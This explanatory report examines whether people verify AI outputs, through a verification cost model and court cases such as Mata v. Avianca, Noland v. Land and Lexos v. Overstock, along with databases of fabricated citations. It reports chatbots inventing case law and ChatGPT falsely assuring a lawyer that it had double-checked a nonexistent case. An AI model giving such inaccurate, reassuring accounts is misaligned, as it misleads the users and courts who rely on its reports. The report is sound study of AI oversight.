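# Do people check AI outputs before acting on them?

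## Why asking for an output is not the same as checking it

After an AI system such as a chatbot or coding assistant produces the output a person asked for, that person decides what to do with it. The output can be wrong, so proposals for using AI in high-stakes work usually include human review before anyone acts on it. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on AI in policing, calls this the most commonly proposed safeguard.

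The requester is the person whose prompt, click or keystroke causes the system to produce an output. A reviewer is a person who examines an output closely enough to have a chance of noticing an error in it. A requester may not review the output, even though they wanted it, are usually there when it arrives, and often stand to lose something if it is wrong. A system that runs only on request therefore doesn't necessarily have a human reviewer for each output.

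### The tool AI assumption

*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Holden Karnofsky, 2012) is an early, explicit statement of the idea. Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, was criticising a research group that expected advanced AI to be an "agent", a system that picks actions and carries them out. He thought a "tool" would be far safer. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the user "to consider, use and export or discard". A tool and an agent can both start by calculating which action does best by some measure. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool shows a person a readable summary of the calculation.

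Karnofsky's argument is mostly about the software. He reasoned that a tool has no goal it could advance by tricking its user, and that in most or all modern programs a programmer can separate the calculating from the executing. He says little about the person's part, although the safety of the arrangement depends heavily on it. If a driver follows every route the map displays, the only difference between the tool and an agent is a short delay.

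An early reply, *Tools versus agents*, argued that "the summary ability is nearly the entirety of the problem", because the person judges only the description on the screen and never the plan behind it. If the system ranked plans by whether people in the future would agree that the summary was good, a plan to kill everyone could come out on top under the label "cure all humans". That example is extreme, but the same problem arises in ordinary use when someone reads a fluent paragraph about a court decision and judges it without seeing the decision itself.

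Four years later, in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he had once thought the tool-agent distinction a strong candidate for explaining why experts seemed unworried about advanced AI, and that he had since changed his view of the risk. This left open whether people judge what tools display. Companies now largely assume that they do. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that chatbot providers warn of mistakes and recommend that users check important information, and that AI agents ask users for approval as they work. Users therefore also have to oversee the AI, but have few of the means to do so.

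### Five acts

A lawyer who asks a chatbot for a precedent is requesting an output. The lawyer reads the output by going through the case name, volume and page number, and quoted sentence that come back, and accepts it by pasting the citation into a brief. Checking, or verification, means comparing the output with something independent of it, such as a source, a test or one's own working. The lawyer would do this by opening the decision in a law database and looking for the quoted sentence. Approving means letting the result go ahead under one's own authority, which the lawyer does by signing and filing the brief.

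A fabricated citation is an AI-generated reference to a case or publication that does not exist. People can rarely detect one just by reading it, because it has a name, a reporter reference, a court and a year, as a real one does.

In *Noland v. Land* (2025), a California Court of Appeal case, the plaintiff's lawyer performed only some of the five acts. He wrote first drafts of his briefs, had ChatGPT "enhance" them, ran the results through other AI platforms to look for errors, and filed them without reading the enhanced text. Of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief, 21 were fabricated. He had requested, accepted and approved the output. He may well have thought that using the other platforms counted as checking, but they only gave him more AI output, and he did not open the decisions themselves. (In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a lawyer had gone back to the same chatbot that invented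 the cases.) The Court of Appeal ruled that no filing should contain a citation that the responsible attorney has not "personally read and verified".

Approval is the act most easily mistaken for checking, because it often carries a legal duty to check. California law, for example, allows sanctions against a lawyer who files without a reasonable inquiry into the legal claims. The lawyer's signature shows who had that duty, but it is weak evidence that the inquiry took place. What an approver can notice also depends on what is on the screen. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person using an AI agent may set the goal, approve a plan, confirm a transaction or inspect the final product, and has different information in each position. A lawyer who approves the plan "find three precedents and add them to the brief" has had no chance to catch a wrong page number.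 If the agent files the brief before asking for approval, its request only notifies the lawyer of the filing.

A person may also accept an output into their work and intend to check it later, which is deferred checking. For example, a lawyer may paste in a citation on Monday and plan to look it up on Friday. Someone observing the lawyer on Monday could not distinguish this from never checking.

People can also check an output and still miss an error. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) distinguish skepticism (recognising that an answer may need verifying), verification, and reliance (whether the answer affects the decision). They also distinguish attempted from successful verification. In Noland, most of the cited cases were real and only the quotations were false, so a lawyer who confirmed only that each case existed would have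 missed most of the fabrications. Over-reliance means following an AI output when it is wrong, and a person can do this whether or not they checked it.

### Four kinds of evidence

Much checking takes place in somebody's head or in another window, so researchers have to get at it indirectly.

The easiest way to find out whether people check AI outputs is to ask them. Their answers are self-reports, unlike evidence from logs or tests. *Alignment Debt* (2025), for example, measures whether respondents report verifying outputs and how many sources they report consulting. Self-reports can cover checks that no program records, and they can include people's reasons. They also depend on memory and on what respondents count as a check, so the lawyer in Noland could have sincerely answered that he checked his briefs for errors.

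Telemetry, the automatic record of what users of a program do, doesn't rely on people's memory and can cover very large numbers of users. It shows whether someone clicked a source link, how long a suggestion stayed on the screen and whether the user accepted it. But it can miss checks made outside the program, so a lawyer who copies a citation from a chatbot and looks it up elsewhere leaves the same trace in the chatbot's log as one who files it without checking. Acceptance rates for code, the share of displayed suggestions that programmers use, have the same limit, as do counts of finished work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a report that an AI system at the payments company Stripe produces more than 1,300 pull requests a week, which are proposed code changes that someone can review before they join a project. It notes that the figure doesn't show how thoroughly people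 review them.

Neither method establishes which outputs were wrong. To know that, researchers plant errors in the outputs and count how many go unnoticed. But the setting is artificial. Participants often have little to lose, they may guess the purpose of the study, and the errors may be much more frequent than in ordinary use. Many experiments also record only the final answer, so they can't show whether a participant who rejected a false answer looked it up, already knew better, or distrusted the machine in general. In the table of 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues compiled, all 18 deal with reliance, six with verification and two with skepticism. Logs help show how participants reached their answers. In one study that Blanchard and colleagues describe, Liu and colleagues recorded 77 people working with a chatbot after injecting plausible misinformation into its answers. The people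 who over-relied most tended to copy whole paragraphs and skip the initial work of understanding the task.

Failures that someone discovers later, like the briefs in Noland, happen with real stakes and without an experimenter. A court record may include the requester's own account of what he did. But nobody counts the briefs in which a lawyer looked up every citation and removed the false ones, so the number of discovered failures is a poor guide to how often people check. It is also only a minimum for the number of errors that got through, because it includes only those that another person caught. In Noland, the opposing lawyers did not alert the court to the fabrications and seem to have learned of them from the court's order.

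### When checking pays

Suppose the requester is neither careless nor ignorant and simply wants to spend time well. Let p be the chance that the output is wrong, d the chance that a check catches the error, L the loss if a wrong output goes through, and c the cost of checking. Checking pays the requester when

p × d × L > c.

Checking a citation is worthwhile when the expected saving is greater than the time the check takes. Suppose a lawyer needs 5 minutes to look up a citation, the lookup catches 80% of false ones, and a false citation in a filed brief takes 600 minutes to repair and explain. If 2% of the chatbot's citations are false, the expected saving is 0.02 × 0.8 × 600 = 9.6 minutes per citation, which is more than the 5 minutes spent checking. If 0.5% are false, the saving falls to 2.4 minutes, so checking takes more time than it saves. The break-even rate is just above 1%.

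The numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. As a system improves, a requester who counts minutes correctly will at some point stop checking, although each remaining error wastes as much time as before. For a thousand citations at the 0.5% rate, checking would take 5,000 minutes, catch four of the five false ones and save 2,400 minutes. Karnofsky similarly suggested in 2012 that people could skip particular steps of human review, in proposals for data collection, once those steps had clearly worked. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) would also let developers relax approval requirements for agents that demonstrate reliability, while matching oversight to the risk and reversibility of each action. In the formula, a low p justifies less checking only if L is not enormous.

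Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model the same trade-off more fully. A worker decides whether to hand a task to an AI system and how much effort to spend verifying the result. Their L is the value of turning a failure into a success, reduced by the cost of redoing the task and by the chance that the worker also gets it wrong. The worker's best choice is always one of three: do the task by hand, delegate and verify, or delegate without verifying. A small drop in the worker's own efficiency can cause a jump from manual work straight to unverified delegation, even though the worker in the basic model is not biased and does not misjudge the AI.

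Real requesters do misjudge p, the probability that an output is wrong, and they decide whether to check based on what they believe p to be. The lawyer in Noland said he had not known that generative AI fabricates legal sources. Because he believed p was close to zero, even a large potential loss would hardly have made checking seem worthwhile.

A value of 0.8 for d is high if the output is long and the check is partial. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) models a verifier who checks a sample of the claims in an output and passes it if none in the sample is false. In Noland, 21 of the 23 quotations in a brief were fabricated, so looking up one at random would expose the problem 91% of the time, and looking up three would make it certain. If only one of the 23 were fabricated, looking up five would give a 22% chance of finding it, and reaching 80% would take 19. A reader who was 80% confident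 in the brief, and thought the alternative was a single false quotation, should be only about 84% confident after checking five and finding nothing wrong.

Expertise does not guarantee a high d either. Huang and colleagues fitted their model to one clinician reading 38 patient cases. The clinician was fully correct on 44.7% of cases alone and 39.5% with the AI system's output, though the output cut the time taken by about a third. The system alone scored 36.8%. The fitted model implied that the clinician had about a 9% chance of catching an AI error. The exercise covered only one person, used a strict standard of success, and was meant to illustrate the method. But if d were 9%, the lawyer's expected saving at a 2% error rate would drop from 9.6 minutes to about one.

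Mitchell and colleagues argue that d also falls with use, because long reliance on automation wears down the skill and vigilance that oversight needs. Requesters who rationally skip checks that aren't worth the effort should resume them when the stakes rise, but requesters who have lost the skill would check and still miss the error.

The cost c varies a good deal between people. A lawyer with a subscription to a law database can open a case in moments, while *Alignment Debt* lists paywalls, poor connections, scarce local reference sources and the price of mobile data as things that slow checking for others. The cost also varies by task. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* argues that general-purpose AI delivers its promised savings only to the extent that people relax their oversight. That is convincing for a summary of a long case file, where a proper check means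 reading the file, but much less so for a citation, which is usually quicker to look up than to find. In studies that *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* draws on, participants engaged more when verification took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more salient, which fits the formula.

Finally, L is the loss to the requester, but someone else may lose more. *PA-User* (2026) simulates a person reading AI-generated content who accepts, verifies or discards each item depending on trust, stakes and remaining effort. When the stakes are set to zero, the simulated user always accepts. A requester who bears only part of the loss also has less reason to check. If the lawyer bears half of the 600 minutes and the court and the client bear the rest, the lawyer's expected saving from checking at a 2% error rate is 4.8 minutes. That is too little to make checking worthwhile for the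 lawyer, although it is still worthwhile for everyone together, whose expected saving is 9.6 minutes. In a numerical example from Huang and colleagues, succeeding rather than failing is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution, and some workers delegate in ways that make sense for them but leave the institution worse off than before it had AI.

In Noland, the court complained that it had spent excessive time trying to track down fabricated authorities. It ordered the lawyer to pay the court $10,000 and give his client a copy of the opinion, and it directed the clerk to send a copy to the State Bar. Sanctions like these shift some of the loss back to the person who requested the output, but only when someone else finds the error.

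## Mata v. Avianca: a lawyer who checked with the same chatbot

In August 2019 a metal serving cart struck Roberto Mata's knee on an Avianca flight from El Salvador to New York. He sued, and in January 2023 the airline asked a federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the claim because he had filed it too late. The Montreal Convention, the treaty that covers injuries on international flights, allows two years to sue, and Mata had taken almost two and a half. His lawyers needed court decisions holding either that New York's three-year limit applied instead or that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused the two-year limit.

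Steven Schwartz, who had practised in New York for about 30 years, did the research. He was not allowed to appear in that court, so Peter LoDuca, a colleague at his small firm, became the lawyer of record and signed what Schwartz wrote. Both later testified before the judge, P. Kevin Castel, whose *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) reconstructs what each did.

### From prompt to signed brief

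The firm used a legal database called Fastcase, but a billing error had restricted its access to federal cases. It did not subscribe to Westlaw or LexisNexis, the two best-known databases. Schwartz turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used for legal research and thought was a "super search engine". He first told it to "argue that the statute of limitations is tolled by bankruptcy of defendant" ("tolled" means paused). The reply supported that position in general terms but cited no cases. He then typed requests such as "show me specific holdings in federal cases" and "show me more cases", and the chatbot, as Castel put it, "complied by making them up". A database with no matching decision would have returned nothing, a sign that the cases might not exist, but ChatGPT generated text that fitted the request.

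The most useful result was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a 2019 decision in which the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that bankruptcy pauses the two-year limit. The brief, LoDuca's *Affirmation in Opposition* (2023), quotes it at length. Schwartz had taken the quotation from an excerpt in the chat, and he did not have the full text of any decision ChatGPT had invented.

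LoDuca signed the brief under penalty of perjury. He testified that he had read it for "flow" and for "large grammatical errors", but he missed that the first page calls the client Roberta Mata instead of Roberto. He didn't open any of the decisions the brief cited, and Castel found no evidence that he asked Schwartz anything about the research.

Schwartz asked ChatGPT for the cases and accepted its output, but he did not have to sign the filing. LoDuca did, and he did not know that Schwartz had used ChatGPT. He trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years who had trusted the chatbot, and signed without checking the sources.

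In *Memorandum of Law*, their defence of Schwartz and the firm, Maulsby, Minkoff and Alger (2023) argued that a lawyer may reasonably rely on a colleague's research. That seems right as a general rule, since a firm would get little done if everyone repeated everyone else's work. But LoDuca knew that Schwartz did not practise in federal court and that the firm's research tools were limited, and Castel held both against him. According to Inner City Press (2023), LoDuca said at the hearing that he should have been more sceptical.

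### Seven chances to check

The two lawyers had at least seven occasions to find out that the cases were false.

| Occasion in 2023 | Available check | What the lawyers did |
|---|---|---|
| Research for the brief | Open each decision that ChatGPT named | Schwartz quoted from the chatbot's excerpts |
| Signing of the brief, filed 1 March | Read the decisions, or ask Schwartz how he found them | LoDuca read for style |
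| Avianca's reply, 15 March | Look up the seven decisions that Avianca could not find | LoDuca forwarded the reply unread; Schwartz read it and did not alert him |
| Court orders of 11 and 12 April to produce the decisions | Ask a law library, or a colleague with Westlaw | Schwartz got two decisions from Fastcase and asked ChatGPT for six |
| Signing of the affidavit, 25 April | Read the attached texts | LoDuca looked the affidavit over and signed |
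| Avianca's letter, 26 April, doubting the texts | Repeat Avianca's searches | Neither lawyer withdrew the brief |
| Court order of 4 May, threatening sanctions | Search an independent database | Schwartz, by his later account, asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real |

Schwartz testified that he knew of free websites that display a decision when someone enters its citation, so cost does not explain much of why he checked with the chatbot. He also testified that he had looked for the full text of *Varghese* and could not find it. It is unclear from his answer whether he looked before the March brief or only before the April affidavit, but Castel noted that either way he later filed a document without disclosing the failed search.

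This was a real check and it gave the right result, but it didn't catch the error because Schwartz explained the result away. "I just never thought it could be made up," he testified. When Avianca's lawyers could not find the case either, he thought it might be unpublished or hard to access. But the brief cited the Federal Reporter, which publishes federal appeals decisions, so it made no sense to think the case was unpublished.

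### Going back to ChatGPT

The April orders required the lawyers to provide copies of nine decisions or risk the dismissal of Mata's case. Schwartz understood from them that the court could not find the cases. He found two on Fastcase, then went back to ChatGPT for six more and attached what it generated. LoDuca's *Affidavit* (2023), which accompanied the copies, stated that he could not locate the ninth and that the six texts might contain "only what is made available by online database", but did not mention ChatGPT. *Lawyers Who Used ChatGPT To Dummy Up Cases* (2023), published by the legal news site Above the Law, argued that if Fastcase had the two genuine decisions, Schwartz should have been suspicious when it did not have the others.

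These texts were much longer than a bare citation, and a lawyer who read them could have noticed many problems. *Varghese* starts as Susan Varghese's claim over the death of George Varghese, turns into Anish Varghese's complaint that an airline refused to let him board, and stops without a conclusion. *Petersen v. Iran Air* confuses the District of Columbia with Washington state and cites itself as precedent. *The ChatGPT Lawyer Explains Himself* (Weiser and Schweber, 2023) reports that Castel read a few lines of one opinion aloud at the hearing and asked Schwartz, "Can we agree that's legal gibberish?"

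How Schwartz obtained the longer texts is still unclear. He filed the log of his original research, but Above the Law pointed out that the defence had attached no log for the April texts. The programmer Simon Willison tried to get ChatGPT to expand the *Varghese* citation and found it surprisingly hard to do without triggering obvious warnings. *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused* (Willison, 2023) therefore suggests that the first filing may have been an innocent mistake and the second a deliberate attempt to cover it. This is weak evidence, because Willison was testing a later version of the program. Castel found, more narrowly, that Schwartz knew enough to think it highly probable that two of the cases did not exist and consciously avoided confirming it.

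The best-known part of the story is a set of phone screenshots in which Schwartz asks ChatGPT whether *Varghese* is a real case. The reply was yes. When he asked for the source, ChatGPT generated an apology and a statement that, "upon double-checking", the case did exist and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis.

It is doubtful that this exchange took place before Schwartz filed anything. In *Affidavit*, sworn in May, Schwartz (2023) wrote that ChatGPT had "assured the reliability of its content", which suggests that he had relied on the answer. In a June declaration he said instead that he asked only after the order of 4 May, when he already suspected the truth, and that the answer confirmed his suspicion. The defence memorandum gives the June version in one passage, but in another it treats the answer as reassurance that he saw no need to doubt at the time. If the June version is correct,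 the screenshots show him testing the chatbot too late to prevent the filings. The April request is better evidence of a check with the same source, because nobody disputes that Schwartz asked ChatGPT for the decisions themselves when the court requested them.

Either way, the answer was nearly useless as a check. Willison explained that ChatGPT could not double-check anything because it continued a conversation with statistically likely text, and that "yes, I double-checked" is a common reply to "are you sure?" The second answer came from the same process as the first, without anyone opening a court record.

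Some invented numbers show how little such an answer should change a lawyer's mind. Suppose the lawyer thinks that a case has an even chance of being real, and that the chatbot replies "yes" for 99% of real cases and 95% of invented ones. After a "yes", the chance that the case is real is

0.99 / (0.99 + 0.95) ≈ 51%.

Now suppose the lawyer searches a database that holds 98% of real decisions and no invented ones. If the case is there, it is real. If it is missing, the chance that it is real falls to

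0.02 / (0.02 + 1) ≈ 2%.

A check is more useful the more its results differ between true and false items. A chatbot's confident tone adds nothing if it is equally confident about both. Asking the same chatbot again can occasionally expose an error, as when Willison sometimes got a reply that ChatGPT could find no information about *Varghese*. A "no" would have been more informative than a "yes", which is almost useless as confirmation. Asking for the full text has the same weakness, because ChatGPT could write one for a case that did not exist.

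### How others found the error

Avianca's lawyers searched for *Varghese* by name and by citation and found nothing. When they received the April texts, they searched Westlaw again and looked up the docket numbers in the federal courts' electronic records, where the numbers led to different cases. The court made its own inquiries, and Castel wrote in *Order to Show Cause* (2023) that neither Westlaw nor Lexis had the decision and that the clerk of the Eleventh Circuit had confirmed that no party called Varghese had appeared there since at least 2010. All of these checks used records that ChatGPT had not helped produce.

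The lawyers who defended Schwartz knew about the fake cases but still left three of them in the table of authorities of their first brief. They caught the mistake themselves.

The case is limited evidence of how often such errors happen, because of how this one came to light. Avianca had a strong motive to search for the cited decisions, and a decision that does not exist is easier to expose than a false summary of a real one. Maulsby and colleagues wrote that Schwartz might be "one of the first" to meet wholly fictitious results, at least in publicly reported decisions, but nobody knows how many lawyers used ChatGPT for research in early 2023. Courts have since dealt with many more filings that cite fictitious decisions.

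Mata v. Avianca shows that a lawyer can fail to check AI output properly despite having experience, a legal duty to check and an opponent certain to read the brief. The case also gives unusual detail about how the checks failed, but this comes largely from two lawyers facing sanctions, and Judge Castel disbelieved some of it.

### The ruling

Castel wrote that there is nothing "inherently improper" about using a reliable AI tool for help. But he said lawyers have to make sure their filings are accurate, and he faulted these two for standing by the cases after others had questioned them. If they had admitted the problem after Avianca's reply or the April orders, he wrote, "the record now would look quite different".

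The timing also mattered legally because the court had raised sanctions itself and so had to find subjective bad faith, not just carelessness. Maulsby and colleagues argued that Schwartz had simply misunderstood a new product. Press coverage was enthusiastic, ChatGPT's website warned only that it "may occasionally generate incorrect information", and the invented cases had plausible judges and docket numbers. They conceded that he should have turned to an independent source once others questioned the cases, but called his failure to do so poor judgement, not bad faith.

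Ignorance is a fair explanation for the February research but a much weaker one for April. By then Schwartz's own search had failed, Avianca had listed the cases it could not find, and he had understood a court order as a sign that the court could not find them either. Castel similarly wrote that sloppy research alone would have been unreasonable but not bad faith. He found that Schwartz acted in bad faith because he stayed silent about the failed searches, gave changing accounts of the screenshots and falsely said that ChatGPT had only "supplemented" other research. LoDuca acted in bad faith by signing the March brief without any inquiry and by swearing to an April affidavit that he had no basis for. He had also obtained extra time for that affidavit by telling the court that he was on vacation, when in fact Schwartz was away.

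Castel accepted that both men were sincerely sorry and had not acted for financial gain. He fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly, and ordered them to send the opinion to Mata and to each judge named as an author of the fake decisions. In a separate opinion, *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* (2023), he dismissed Mata's claim because it was brought after the two-year limit. ChatGPT's first answer to Schwartz, that the bankruptcy had paused the limit, was therefore also wrong.

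## Fabricated citations in court filings since 2023

Judge Castel's order made the risk of invented citations widely known in June 2023. Simon Willison hoped at the time that the story would "inoculate" lawyers against repeating the mistake. Two years later, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) called this naive and linked to a new database of court decisions about filings with invented citations, compiled by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and lecturer.

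### Charlotin's database

Charlotin started the list in April 2025. He was teaching about the limits of language models and had found little data on hallucinations, the false statements and references that these models generate.

| Date | Decisions listed |
|---|---|
| 1 July 2025 | 160 |
| 29 December 2025 | 712 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 |

Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gives the December figure and reports that courts wrote about 90% of those decisions in 2025. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, recorded the October total. The latest figure comes from Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

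Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court discusses AI use in more than a passing reference and finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is not enough, although Charlotin makes exceptions for some decisions in which nobody confirmed the alleged AI use. The material may be an invented case, a false quotation from a real case or a wrong account of what a case decided. Some entries record only a warning. Charlotin doesn't try to track every fake citation or every use of AI in court filings.

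New decisions may have become less frequent in 2026. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Part of this decline is probably due to delays in finding decisions. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 decisions from earlier years, but the list held only 712 at the end of December 2025. Charlotin therefore seems to have found about 230 older decisions during 2026. He will presumably keep finding decisions from the summer and autumn too, and 86 more from the third quarter would bring it level with the present figure for the first.

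Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. If he is right, lawyers receive fewer false citations from AI, and the decline is not evidence that they check more.

### Who files them

Most entries involve people who represent themselves, in the United States and elsewhere. *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts* (Macintosh Zheng, 2026) identifies 111 public Canadian decisions from January 2024 to 10 March 2026 in which the court flagged non-existent cases. In 82 of these decisions, the court found or presumed that AI had generated those cases. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) lists 100 British entries, including suspected and disputed ones.

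| Collection | Entries | People without lawyers | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US entries in Charlotin's database, counted by Vaquill | 1,492 | 59% | 39% |
| Canada, Macintosh Zheng | 111 | 78% | up to 22% |
| United Kingdom, Lee | 100 | 64% | 18% |

Macintosh Zheng argues that people without legal training have no reason to doubt a confident, well-formatted list of cases. They also never received the professional warning that lawyers did. The figures for lawyers alone are therefore a better guide to whether the profession learned from Mata. Vaquill counted 4 US entries involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 12 October.

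In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn looked up the size of the lawyers' firms, which the database doesn't record, for 114 US cases decided by early October 2025. Of the 129 firms and government offices involved, 65 were solo practices and 51 were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers, together 90%. Only two firms had more than 1,000 lawyers. The filing came from the plaintiff's side in 56% of cases.

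Pfefferkorn did not measure what share of all court filings small firms produce, and she describes the US profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so the 90% figure does not establish that small firms check less. A firm with few staff may well have nobody free to check a brief, but the figure can't show how much that matters.

Only 34 of her cases identified the AI tool. Of these, 18 involved ChatGPT and several others involved AI products from the legal publishers Westlaw and LexisNexis. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in specialised legal research tools, so lawyers who pay for these tools still have to read the decisions they cite.

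### The duty to check

US federal courts required lawyers to check their sources long before ChatGPT existed. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs or files a paper certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious argument for changing the law. The rule also applies to people without lawyers. Judge Julie Robinson of the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas explained in *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (2026) that a lawyer who signs a filing cannot delegate this duty to a colleague. She quoted an appeals court's 2024 ruling that lawyers must at least read the authorities they rely on, and thereby confirm that they exist.

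The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) gives ethical guidance on generative AI. Under the opinion, managing lawyers should set clear policies and make sure staff are trained. How much verification is needed depends on the tool and the task. This is sensible for legal work in general, since a draft email to a client needs less checking than a court brief. But Rule 11 leaves lawyers much less discretion in checking the citations in a brief.

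Some courts have added their own rules. In 2023 Judge Brantley Starr in Texas ordered that filings be written without AI or checked by a person against printed law reports or traditional databases, according to the Washington Examiner's *Lawyers embrace AI tools amid lack of uniform rules in courts*. The Florida Supreme Court amended its rules in May 2026 so that filings must include verification that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Canada's Federal Court requires parties to disclose AI use, and Ontario requires them to certify that every cited case is authentic.

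These rules require different things. Starr's order specified an independent source to check against, while the Florida rule covers the accuracy of the citations, whoever or whatever produced them. Under a disclosure rule, the judge learns only that someone used AI. An order by Davis (2026), a federal magistrate judge in Texas, requires a certification about AI use and treats any filing without one as prepared without AI, so a lawyer who uses AI and forgets the certification could make a risky filing look like an ordinary one.

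### Lexos v. Overstock: five signatures

Lexos, a patent owner, was suing the retailer Overstock over technology that changes the image of a cursor on a website. Overstock asked the court to exclude Lexos's technical expert because he had used an incomplete definition of a key term. Sandeep Seth, who had practised law for more than 30 years, drafted most of Lexos's response.

In June 2025 Seth used ChatGPT as a "shortcut" to find helpful decisions. For a second draft, he told it to take the role of a judge and write an order in Lexos's favour, with supporting case law. Like Schwartz in Mata, he specified the conclusion he wanted. ChatGPT generated authorities that seemed to support it, and he did not check them.

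The court listed eleven problems in the brief. Only one was a case that did not exist, and another was a wrong citation for a real case. Most of the others were invented quotations attributed to real decisions or false accounts of what those decisions held. As in Noland, checking that the cases existed would have missed most of the errors.

*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free service that looks up citations, with a version for developers that can compare a whole brief with more than 18 million of them. The service can flag an invented case quickly, but someone still has to read a real case to find out whether it supports the argument. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports that the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, observed in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law.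 Looking up citations therefore catches less of the problem than it did in 2023.

Seth was one of five lawyers who signed the brief, and none of them had checked it. He wrote that he had meant to check the citations before filing but failed to, either because he thought he already had or because of his state of mind, since his mother and aunt were both dying. Michael Doell, a junior lawyer, made small edits and was not expected to review the law. Christopher Joe, who led the case, and Kenneth Kula never opened the document.

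David Cooper was local counsel, a lawyer admitted in the district whom the out-of-state lawyers needed in order to file. He received the draft on the day it was due and read it in full, but he did not check the citations because none of them drew his attention. He had caught an incomplete citation in an earlier draft in the same case. Careful reading can reveal a missing page number, but an invented quotation with a complete citation looks normal.

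Four of the five left the legal research to Seth, so their signatures added almost no protection. If each of the five had instead decided independently, with an even chance of checking the citations, the chance that nobody checked would have been 1 in 32, or about 3%.

Overstock's lawyers found the errors and attached a table of them to their reply. Robinson did not notice the problem until several months later, when she reviewed Lexos's request to correct the brief. In February 2026 she ruled that all five lawyers had violated Rule 11. Unlike Castel, she did not need to find bad faith, because she applied an objective standard of reasonableness.

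Robinson fined Seth $5,000 and revoked his permission to appear in her court. She fined Joe and Kula $3,000 each, also sanctioned Cooper, and imposed no further penalty on Doell. Joe and Kula had noted that their firm banned AI. Robinson replied that a ban without training, enforcement or verification was not enough, particularly when the firm filed briefs with outside lawyers whom the ban did not cover.

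### The Delaware order on local counsel

According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a magistrate judge in a Delaware federal case found that three lawyers had violated professional conduct rules over a 2025 brief with AI-generated authorities. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them but did not fine local counsel, who took responsibility for the errors even though he said he had received the brief at the last minute.

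In both Delaware and Kansas, the local lawyer still had a duty even though the brief arrived late. But the two orders give local counsel different incentives. If local counsel can avoid a fine by accepting responsibility afterwards, they have less reason to insist on seeing a draft earlier. Leniency does, however, encourage lawyers to admit errors. In a Fifth Circuit case that Vaquill describes, the court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed a lighter sanction if the lawyer had responded more forthrightly.

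Neither approach gives a local lawyer more time on deadline day. The lawyer can ask for an extension or refuse to sign, but both are awkward when a client's case depends on the filing. An agreement to deliver drafts several days early would address the problem more directly than a fine afterwards.

Fake citations have reached courts in other cases where an out-of-state lawyer worked with local counsel. In *Versant Funding LLC v. Teras*, a 2025 Florida case, an out-of-state lawyer used AI to prepare a filing with an invented citation, and neither he nor the local lawyer who filed it checked the citation. In a case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, local counsel had sworn to the court that he would remain responsible for an out-of-state colleague's filings. Mealey's *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI's Fake Cites* (2026) reports that a motion in that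 case contained eight fake citations from a leading legal research tool.

### Why sanctioned lawyers say they did not check

The out-of-state lawyer in Versant said he had never used AI for legal work and was unfamiliar with the process. Another lawyer, in an order reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), partly blamed not normally practising law, although he had been a lawyer for nearly 40 years. He also relied on local counsel to manage court filings, and Cooper, in Kansas, had relied on the lawyers who wrote the draft. If each side of such an arrangement expects the other to check the citations, they go unchecked.

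Pfefferkorn, drawing on an article by the news site 404 Media, also cites heavy caseloads, unreliable colleagues, health problems and caring for relatives. These pressures probably fall hardest on small practices, but they can't explain every case. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a federal government lawyer used AI to draft a brief and filed it without verifying the contents, which included fabricated quotations. The judge cited the lawyer's lack of candour as well as his failure to check, but limited the sanction to a public reprimand because of the professional consequences the lawyer had already suffered.

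All these explanations are self-reports from people hoping for a lighter penalty. Inexperience or a family crisis is easier to admit than having guessed that nobody would check the citations. Ignorance has also become a weaker excuse. Robinson held that any reasonably competent lawyer should by now know of the risk. Yet few of the lawyers blamed the difficulty of looking up a case. They mostly said that they lacked time, suspected nothing, or believed somebody else had checked.

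### Did sanctions and certificates help?

Financial penalties have grown. In April 2025 a New York magistrate judge put the usual range at $1,500 to $5,000. By December an Oregon court had fined a lawyer $15,500, and an Illinois firm and one of its partners had to pay their opponents $59,500. The largest US amount that Vaquill found in a case involving a lawyer was about $110,000, which can include the other side's legal fees, but the median was only $3,000.

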